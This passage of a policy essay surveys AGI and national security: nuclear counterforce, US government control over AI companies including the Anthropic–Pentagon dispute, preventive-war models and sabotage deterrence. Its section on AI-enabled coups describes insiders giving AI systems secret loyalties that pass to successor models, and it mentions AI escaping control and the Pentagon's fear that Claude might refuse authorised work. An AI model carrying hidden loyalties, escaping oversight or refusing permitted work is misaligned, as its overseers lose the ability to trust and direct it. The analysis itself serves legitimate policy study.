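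The most detailed argument is more recent and does not depend on such exotic weapons. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, and lists what an attacker would have to do:

- stop the rival from launching as soon as it detects the attack
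- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its silos
- intercept any missiles that survive
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Much of this would depend on satellites. A moving submarine can leave a faint wake on the surface, which radar satellites can detect in some conditions. In clear weather, satellites that measure depth with pulses of light could find even a stationary submarine up to 200 metres down. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The radar satellites would also look for launchers on land. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this would cut the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and weaken the moral objection to a strike. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down the remaining missiles. The United States is already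 working on parts of this, including radar satellites, the first of which it plans to launch in 2028, and a missile defence system called Golden Dome.

Pimpale's economic argument is based on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side that builds missiles wins any spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missiles stayed at $1 million, the side that builds interceptors would win.

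But that is a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale predicts a tenfold one. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor and the missile equally expensive, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. Even a tenfold cut looks difficult on his figures for two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would still be between a third and a half of what they are now. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and components. Pimpale thinks this is possible because some components are expensive mainly for the engineering and testing behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand.

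### The case that it could not

Missile defence shows how demanding the task is. Suppose a rival launches 200 warheads, about as many as one submarine can carry, and the defence stops 99 per cent of them. Two still arrive, and each can destroy the centre of a city. If each interception independently has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of stopping all 200 is about 13 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the defence would need to be about 99.95 per cent reliable against each warhead.

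Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99 per cent of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear missiles would have got through. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. Winter-Levy cites an estimate that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

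An attacker that struck first would have fewer missiles to intercept, so it might not need a perfect strike or a perfect defence. If the strike destroyed 95 per cent of a rival's 600 warheads and the defence stopped 95 per cent of the rest, one or two would arrive. But warheads are concentrated. If the attacker missed a single submarine carrying 200 warheads, the same defence would let about ten through.

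An attacker must therefore find every submarine at once, which is very hard. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Submarines can also stay in protected waters near home. Fearon relays a suggestion that the great powers could even put them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal.

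Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. Intelligence agencies collect more satellite images than analysts can examine, and AI is well suited to finding a particular kind of truck in millions of pictures. Even a rough location helps, because it reduces the area an attacker has to bombard. But the defender can respond cheaply with nets over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks, and in a crisis it could also attack the satellites. It doesn't need AI as good as the leading state's to do any of this.

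A cyberattack on command systems might delay retaliation while other weapons hit their targets. But some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and the important networks have backups that use different software. Cutting off the leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone.

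An attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike against the real targets. It would have to rely on simulations of secret systems, and testing malware on an enemy's nuclear network might look like the start of an attack. Fearon cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining the sensor data needed for such a strike may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy doesn't go that far, but he and Lalwani doubt that a president would risk the country's survival by relying on an AI system to find every Chinese warhead.

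If a disarming strike did become possible, the rival could still deliver bombs by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances, and a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities in advance. Someone could reply that AGI would overcome these methods too, for example by detecting all smuggling or controlling people's minds. Fearon objects that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy can be shown to work against it.

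### Where the two sides disagree

Experts disagree about how much damage a leader would accept, and advances in technology cannot settle the question. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a rival's weapons achieves little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, AI might make American threats more believable even if it could not guarantee a perfect strike.

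The other disagreement is about whether a rival could adapt in time. It can move its launchers and build more decoys, but it may be too slow if AI improves very quickly. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons protect a state without a comparable AI base only temporarily, because it will eventually fail to keep up. Winter-Levy accepts that a fast takeoff could create dangerous periods in which one side is exposed. He adds that rivals may not notice if a state gets better at analysing the intelligence it already has, whereas they would see it placing sensors throughout the sea or building huge missile defences.

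The leading state could secretly use better analysis to find a rival's nuclear weapons, but it would have no new defense against any it missed. Building such a defense would take years, and rivals would see it happening. A lead of a few months therefore looks too short to free a state from the threat of Russian or Chinese retaliation, unless AI progress also removes most of the delays in building and testing weapons. A lead of several years over a rival that could not afford to respond would be more dangerous. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) treats the survival of deterrence as a more important question than who builds AGI.

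Trying to escape retaliation could cause a disaster even if it could never succeed. *Against racing to AGI* argues that as a disarming strike becomes more feasible, every nuclear power has to assume that its own weapons are at greater risk. It might attack early, or give junior officers the authority to launch missiles in case an enemy cuts them off from their leaders, which makes an accidental war more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects states that trust their ability to retaliate to be less likely to connect AI to their nuclear forces in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might also make nuclear weapons easier to protect in some respects, so the state leading in AI could reduce this danger by sharing defensive technology.

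Mitre and Predd's five "hard national security problems" cover more than the nuclear balance. AGI might:

- suddenly produce decisive "wonder weapons"
- shift the global balance of power
- help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction
- lead to artificial agents that threaten security themselves
- make relations between states less stable.

Fearon thinks wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He would rather governments paid attention to the danger of non-experts with biological weapons, which a lead over China would not remove.

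### Loss of control

A state gains little from a system it cannot trust to follow orders. The leader has to test its AI thoroughly before relying on it, and competition leaves less time for testing. Miles Brundage, writing in the same RAND volume as Fearon, argues that rivalry already encourages companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable.

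The leader can limit the risk by having people approve important decisions, but it then loses some of the speed that made AI valuable. If it gives the AI more authority, a failure does more damage. Weisiger expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots, as current systems do, which an enemy would look for and exploit. The leader might then lose a battle or its reputation with allies, and the rival would gain. But if the leader lost control of a superintelligence altogether, the rival would probably suffer too.

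### Politics at home

The leading state also has to stay united while AI changes who has jobs and money. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion these effects, because a loss of social cohesion could weaken a country at home and abroad. AI can suggest policies, but Fearon points out that it cannot establish what a fair distribution of the gains would be. If people who expect to lose their jobs can block the adoption of AI, a country with the best system may use it less than a rival with a slightly worse one.

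An authoritarian government could impose the changes more easily, especially with the obedient robotic police and soldiers that Aschenbrenner fears. But Fearon cites research on "AI-enabled coups", according to which officials or the heads of AI projects could secretly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves. A dictator who replaced his generals with AI would still have to worry about the loyalty of the engineers who build and maintain it, and an elected government would face a similar problem.

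### One centre of power or many

All five channels work differently if many organisations can build AGI. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) explores eight scenarios covering both centralised and decentralised development. One, "Cold War 2", is named after a period with two superpowers, and another, "The New '90s", after a period with one.

In centralised development, a few large projects produce the best systems, probably under close government supervision. The state that controls the leading project can decide who uses its systems, so its lead is more likely to become power over other states. If two states each have such a project, they may settle into a rivalry like the Cold War, with other countries dependent on one or the other. Centralisation also makes the leader's mistakes more dangerous, because there are fewer independent systems to compensate for them.

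If AI development is dispersed, through open-weight models or many competing laboratories, no state can easily withhold AI from the rest. The leader has less to bargain with, and smaller countries have more freedom. But more governments, companies and terrorist groups can then use AI to do harm. Fearon thinks the United States and China would share an interest in keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, but he expects this to be extremely difficult because the same capabilities have so many legitimate uses.

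## How a democratic government would take control of a company's system

Private companies train America's frontier models, own the weights and decide how customers may use them. If one of these companies built AGI, the federal government would still have to gain access to the system, or at least the power to decide who else could use it. Its milder options depend on the company's agreement, and the more forceful ones mostly depend on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

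### From buying access to nationalisation

A government's simplest option is to buy access. Procurement law lets agencies sign contracts with AI companies, and the Pentagon has built Anthropic's Claude models into its information systems. But a seller can limit how customers use its product or refuse to sell at all. The government can then buy from a competitor. It can also exclude a supplier from its systems if it considers the supplier a security risk.

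Testing a model before release tells officials what it can do while they still have time to prepare. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, runs such tests with the companies' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI have supplied models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Compulsory testing would need a law. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would immediately block a permit system that had no basis in a statute. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI. Open-weight models are a further difficulty in the United States, because Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them, according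 to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026).

The government can also offer companies help with security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that keeping model weights safe from a determined state may be impossible without government help. In return, a company could agree to background checks on its staff, or to officials on its premises who would see what it was building. This takes no new law, but the government has influence only as long as the company values the protection.

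The government can impose export controls without a company's consent. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and the Commerce Department can tell a single company in a confidential letter that it needs a licence. The department sent Anthropic such a letter on 12 June 2026, barring foreigners from using two of its models, and the company withdrew both from all its customers.

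The legal basis for that order is uncertain. Sending model weights abroad is probably an export, but a foreigner who asks a model a question sees only the answer. Under Commerce's rules, showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology, and the department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the government to reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing. The same rules don't count finished software as a release, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. They also exempt software that is already widely available, so they would do little to control an open-weight model once it is published.

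In an emergency, the president can use Title I of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make a company put government contracts ahead of its other work or accept a contract it doesn't want. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is best suited to goods that a company already knows how to make. It is less suited to research, because the government can't order researchers to have ideas, and employees who disliked the project could leave for another company or country.

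A government-led consortium would combine several companies' researchers and chips in one project. It might need coordination more than public money. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with a responsible project that came close to AGI first and to start assisting it. Competitors that pool their work usually risk an antitrust case. The Defense Production Act gives them a defence if they act under a government-approved agreement, though it can't make them trust each other.

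Nationalisation would bring the system, and perhaps the whole company, into public ownership. A president would struggle to do this alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authorisation from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for private property it takes. Researchers might also resign in protest, leaving the state without the people who could build the next model. A smaller step is to buy part of a company, as the government did in 2025 with 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. RUSI notes that Trump has also favoured taking stakes in AI companies.

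### The chance of a government-led project

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a workshop's estimates of how likely the US government was to lead such a project. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy took part in the three-hour online session, which was held before 2026. The policy experts' past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

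The organisers wanted a more testable threshold than AGI, so they defined AIR-10, a system that would make leading teams' research on algorithms and model designs ten times as fast. Participants estimated the chance that the government would have led the project if someone in the United States built the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035. To count as leading it, the government had to decide when training started and stopped, and to acquire the finished model.

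Each participant first made an estimate alone. They then read each other's pseudonymous estimates and reasons, and looked at data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 per cent of the megaprojects in that collection but only 23 per cent of the advances in AI. After a discussion, they made their final estimates.

On average they gave a government-led project a 34 per cent chance. The experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28 per cent. Participants also gave a range for their own uncertainty, which ran on average from 11 to 61 per cent. They divided the 34 per cent among five routes:

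| Route | Average estimate | An argument for it | An argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | The government would not have to pick a winner. | Rival companies may work together badly. |
| Contract with one company | 9% | Companies already want to build the system and would gain money and legal protection. | The government would have to pick a winner. |
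| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the researchers. | Government laboratories are far behind in chips and talent. |
| Nationalisation during the project | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for drastic action. | The public and the companies would probably oppose it. |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A breakthrough by a military adversary could call for a quick response. | Companies are already trying to build such a system. |

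On average, participants saw a 46 per cent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would run the project if the government led it. Multiplying this by their average estimate of the chance that the government would lead gives about a 16 per cent chance that a military or intelligence project builds the first AIR-10.

The participants' estimate of government involvement was lower than the 59 per cent they would have reached by giving all five groups of past innovations equal weight. Four participants thought the US government would prefer to support private companies, and four thought it would move too slowly if AIR-10 arrived within a few years.

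Eleven opinions about an unprecedented event are weak evidence, and the discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. A bigger reason for caution is the strict definition of a government-led project. It excludes cases where the government takes over a model after a company has finished it, which three participants considered more likely, and cases where the government can stop a training run but never acquires the model. The chance that the US government gets some form of control is therefore much higher than 34 per cent, and in 2026 it gained a good deal of control without leading any project.

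### What officials might do in a crisis

In Two Moonshots, the RAND exercise summarised by Predd and colleagues after six runs, players advised Washington on a new "AGI". In the first round, intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company claimed to have crossed the AGI threshold and asked the government for direct support.

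The players had to judge whether either claim was true, and they wanted the government to have experts who could find out quickly. They also wanted a framework for working with AI companies as the technology became more powerful. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulations to speed up American work on AI. Some saw an opportunity to give laboratories sensitive, even classified, data.

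The players disagreed about China. Those who worried most about falling behind recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's. Those who worried more about a threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Believing that a first-mover advantage would last also made players more willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China.

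The exercise was one of nine scenarios that RAND had run a total of 52 times by late 2025, according to Rich Girven, who works on the project. Each session lasted about two hours, long enough to expose disagreements but too short to test whether an agency could carry out the players' advice. The company in the scenario had also gone to the U.S. government willingly, but a few months after RAND published its summary, a real company refused what the government wanted.

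### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept similar language. Anthropic refused two days later, according to a chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion.

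On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

Both sides could appeal to democratic principles. Hegseth wrote that soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Voters had elected Trump, and nobody had elected Anthropic to decide which lawful operations could use AI. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, makes the practical argument that the military faces uncertainty when the maker of a vital system keeps control over its lawful uses. In Anthropic's favour, a private company is normally free to choose what it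 sells. The law may also allow more than voters would accept, because legislators wrote much of it when no government had the staff to analyse everyone's records.

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. One covers military procurement, and the other is a 2018 law on supply-chain security across the federal government.

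In late August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record "slim" and noted that the ban on contractors covered even business unrelated to the military. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

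The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, then ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority held that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

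Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably rehear the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

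### Control over releases

While that case went on, the government was also gaining influence over when companies could release their models. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at cybersecurity work, including finding weaknesses that hackers could use. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

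The order created a procedure for the most capable models. Agencies develop classified tests of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases such a model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The procedure is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

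Ten days later the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but officials asked it to wait, so on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called this "bad news", and the company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to the intelligence firm Stratfor. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad release.

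The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing because the administration sets the standard, decides who gets early access and approves release dates. The liberal think tank sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other company. RUSI adds that each company bargains alone, and that a company the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk is poorly placed to refuse "voluntary" access.

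The limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks, and a short delay can give defenders time to repair weaknesses that a new model might expose. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But an ordinary licensing law would state the standard companies had to meet and let them appeal. An informal system does neither, and when a company agrees to a request, there is no order for a court to strike down.

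Secrecy makes the arrangement harder to judge. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, lists what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share them with foreign governments.

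Some of Trump's allies object for a different reason. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that restricting access departs from Trump's pro-innovation strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). At the start of October, Trump announced another voluntary arrangement, an accord on concerns about AI signed by the leaders of six big American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

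### Who can stop the government misusing it

Courts can review the government's actions, but the two Anthropic rulings suggest that the result may depend on which statute the government uses and how far judges defer to it on national security. Courts are also slow. Almost nine months after the Pentagon's ban, Anthropic was still waiting to learn whether it would get another hearing. If AI progress speeds up, a lead could become decisive in less time than that.

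Congress could write the rules in advance. The Center for American Progress suggests giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. The government would have to disclose each use of the power, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Amodei takes a similar position, even though his company has suffered most from the government's existing powers. According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, he wants the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors find too dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The James Madison Institute doubts that such a power would stay within its limits and expects it to become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

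Companies can refuse to cooperate, as Anthropic did. But OpenAI signed its own agreement to supply AI for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. Having several suppliers prevents one company from vetoing an elected government's policy and protects the military if one system is faulty. But it also lets a president choose the supplier with the fewest objections. RUSI thinks a standard shared by all the laboratories would help them resist pressure together. A law would be firmer because it would bind the government as well as every supplier.

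### How a few people could seize power

Someone who wants to overthrow a democracy normally needs the help of many others, who can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a leader who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems would no longer need their cooperation.

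Politicians, military officers or company executives could use AI to seize power in three ways. A head of government could openly replace people with AI that obeys him instead of the law. Someone inside an AI project could give a system a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later systems it helped build. Or a small group could keep the most powerful model to itself and use it to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else had something weaker.

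Nationalisation would take a dangerous system away from a company's executives, but it would also put that system under the president, who already commands the armed forces. A consortium that absorbed all the leading companies would also concentrate power, because no outsider would have a model good enough to check its work. Leaving the companies independent would keep rivals in place, but a company that pulled far ahead could itself become a danger.

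Today's AI can't replace an army, but a smaller abuse could come much sooner. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly makes his own party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and excludes the opposition. The party in power would have a better model for its campaign than its opponents, and voters might never find out.

To stop any small group from having the best AI to itself, a government could share its most capable systems with Congress, the courts and independent experts, and require several people to approve sensitive uses. Outside auditors could check the systems for hidden loyalties, and strict security inside a laboratory would make it harder for one person to tamper with a model. Developers could also train AI to refuse illegal orders, as a soldier should.

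The Anthropic case shows how difficult that last safeguard could be in practice. Anthropic forbids the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which are among the tools that someone planning a coup would want most. Yet the Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse authorised work, and the court in Washington accepted that fear as a reason to exclude it. Commanders need to know in advance what a system will refuse to do, and they may not trust a company that can change the answer. They could more easily plan around limits that Congress had written into law and independent testers had checked.

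## How rivals would react to an American lead

A rival government would probably learn of an American breakthrough late, from a company's announcement or a spy's report. It would have to respond before it knew how long the lead would last or how much control the US government had over the system. It could try to catch up, steal, sabotage, attack, bargain or wait, or do several of these at once.

### What makes each option attractive

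| Option | Why a rival might choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Catch up | It keeps the peace and brings economic gains, even for a country that stays second. | It fails if the leader advances faster than the rival can copy. |
| Steal | It is the fastest way to close a gap in technology. | The rival still needs chips to run what it has stolen. |
| Sabotage | It buys time at less risk than an open attack. | Nobody knows how much time, and the leader may retaliate. |
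| Attack | It might end the lead for years. | It could start a nuclear war. |
| Bargain | The rival can win concessions while it still has something to threaten. | The leader may break its promises once it is stronger. |
| Wait | It costs nothing now, and the lead may turn out to be short or harmless. | The other options may disappear in the meantime. |

How a rival responds depends on what its leaders believe about AI. If they see it as an ordinary industry, they will mostly try to catch up, with some theft. If they expect the winner to dominate everyone else, they may think catching up would take too long and begin to see an attack as reasonable. If they fear that humans will lose control of AI, they have a reason to stop the American project even if they trust American intentions. They also have a reason to bargain, because their own project would be just as dangerous to them.

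A rival would lose some options sooner than others. It can keep copying for as long as the leader keeps releasing models. Sabotage works best before the leader has finished its system and stored copies in several places. Bargaining also gets harder, because a rival that can no longer do any damage has little to trade.

### Why a rival might fight before it falls behind

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so if they roughly agree on who would win, they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon, who also wrote the sceptical RAND essay on AGI and nuclear weapons, explained in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) why they sometimes fail. One reason is that each side knows things about its strength that it wants to hide or exaggerate. Another is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself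 to keep it once it is stronger.

Preventive war, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later, comes from a commitment problem. The rising state would rather promise its rival a permanent fair share than fight today. But the rival knows that no court or police force will hold the rising state to that promise once it is much stronger. In "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed why the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. The rising state can compensate its rival only with what it can give now, so no offer is large enough if the rival stands to lose more than that.

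Suppose the United States and a rival are dividing a prize worth 1 in each period, and each side values the next period's benefits at 90 per cent of this period's. Holding the whole prize for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. If the rival attacks now, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole prize for ever, so war is worth 5 − c to it, where c is its losses from fighting.

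If the rival waits, the most the United States can offer it this period is the whole prize, worth 1. Next period there is a probability π that the United States has become unbeatable and takes everything. If that doesn't happen, the two sides are still evenly matched, and the rival can expect half the prize from then on, worth 5. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

1 + 0.9 × 5 × (1 − π)

The rival attacks if war is worth more than this, which happens when π is greater than (c + 0.5) ÷ 4.5.

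| Cost of war to the rival (c) | Value of war | The rival attacks if π is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 4 or more | 1 or less | never |

When fighting has a cost of 2, the rival fights only if it thinks the United States is more likely than not to become unbeatable in the next period. When the cost is 4, or 40 per cent of the prize's maximum total value, it doesn't fight even if it is certain to lose everything by waiting.

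The rival doesn't need to be aggressive to attack. If the United States could commit to leaving the rival half the prize permanently, peace would be worth 5 and the rival would stay at peace whenever war had any cost. Offering more now is a poor substitute for that commitment. The most the United States can offer now is all of this period's prize, and offering that instead of half would raise the threshold at c = 2 only from 0.44 to 0.56.

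### What the example leaves out

In the example, a beaten rival gets nothing, which is the worst case. If the rival expected to keep even a quarter of the prize, waiting would be worth at least 3.25, and at c = 2 it would never attack. An American promise of restraint could therefore prevent a war if the rival believed it.

The example also overstates what war would achieve. In it, a victorious rival wins the whole prize permanently, but missile strikes on data centres would probably only delay the American project, and the delay might be short if engineers had stored copies of the model elsewhere. An attack that delays the project by a year is worth much less than 5.

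Nobody would know π either. Two intelligence agencies could study the same laboratory and estimate π at 0.1 and 0.7. At c = 2, one estimate leads to peace and the other to war. The United States might also misjudge its rival's beliefs and offer too little.

Finally, the rival could also choose sabotage. Suppose that sabotage lowers its payoff by 0.5, including the risk of retaliation, and halves π. If the American offer stays the same, sabotage followed by waiting is worth up to 5 − 2.25π. With these numbers, a rival would prefer sabotage to doing nothing once π passes about 0.22, and to a war at c = 2 until π reaches about 0.89.

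### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already restrains the great powers. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to disable the project. Rivals would have a motive because the AI would endanger them whether it escaped control or obeyed its owners.

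They describe a ladder of measures that a rival could climb:

- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
- covert sabotage, for example by insiders who corrupt training data or hackers who quietly spoil a training run
- open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply
- missile strikes on data centres or the power stations that serve them
- wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

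The lower steps have a precedent in Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the missile strikes to be unnecessary, but think nobody could stop them. A data centre above ground has no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. Satellites could easily spot a "Manhattan Project" in the American desert, and they don't believe China would wait for the project to finish.

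"Superintelligence Strategy" does not expect mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to stay stable without work. The powers would have to tell each other how they would respond to particular actions. The paper also recommends that they build large data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. Inspections would help a rival tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots. AI systems might one day carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was keeping to the rules, so that human inspectors would not see the other side's secrets.

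The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and everyone knows roughly what it would do. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack, since engineers may blame an ordinary fault. This helps a saboteur avoid detection, but sabotage won't deter anyone if the victim mistakes it for a software bug.

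A rival also has to notice the project in time. Satellites can find a new data centre, but they can't show that researchers in an existing one have found a better algorithm or have started to let AI run the research. If that kind of progress produced the decisive lead, the rival might see nothing to sabotage until it was too late. It might also attack a harmless project out of caution. MAIM is a more convincing account of why governments will be tempted to sabotage each other than of why that temptation would keep everyone safe.

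### The argument that racing defeats itself

The case for an American race to superintelligence usually assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, care most about survival and understand what is at stake. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that these assumptions make racing a mistake.

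If China understands that an American superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it has strong reason to try to stop the project. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could avoid this. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but those who argue for racing assume that it does. The United States might keep the project secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or China might believe it can win the race itself, but then the race is close and an American victory is uncertain.

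China could attack with malware or conventional missiles rather than start an all-out war, and hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman point out that a non-nuclear option might make an attack more likely, because it seems safer to the attacker. China would also know American aims from public statements. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

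If the United States avoided a war, it would still have to keep control of a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower. If it kept control, whoever ran the system could use that power against American democracy. A race makes both dangers worse by encouraging secrecy and leaving less time for safety work.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would most like neither to race, and races only because it fears the other will. Good inspections can solve a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma they help only if backed by penalties large enough to change what each side prefers.

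The argument works well against people who hold both assumptions, such as Aschenbrenner. It is weaker against someone who expects a smaller advantage, because then a rival has less reason to attack and the leading country has less to gain by racing. The argument also depends on governments wanting security above all. A government that wanted to dominate other countries would prefer winning to mutual restraint, and the trust dilemma would disappear.

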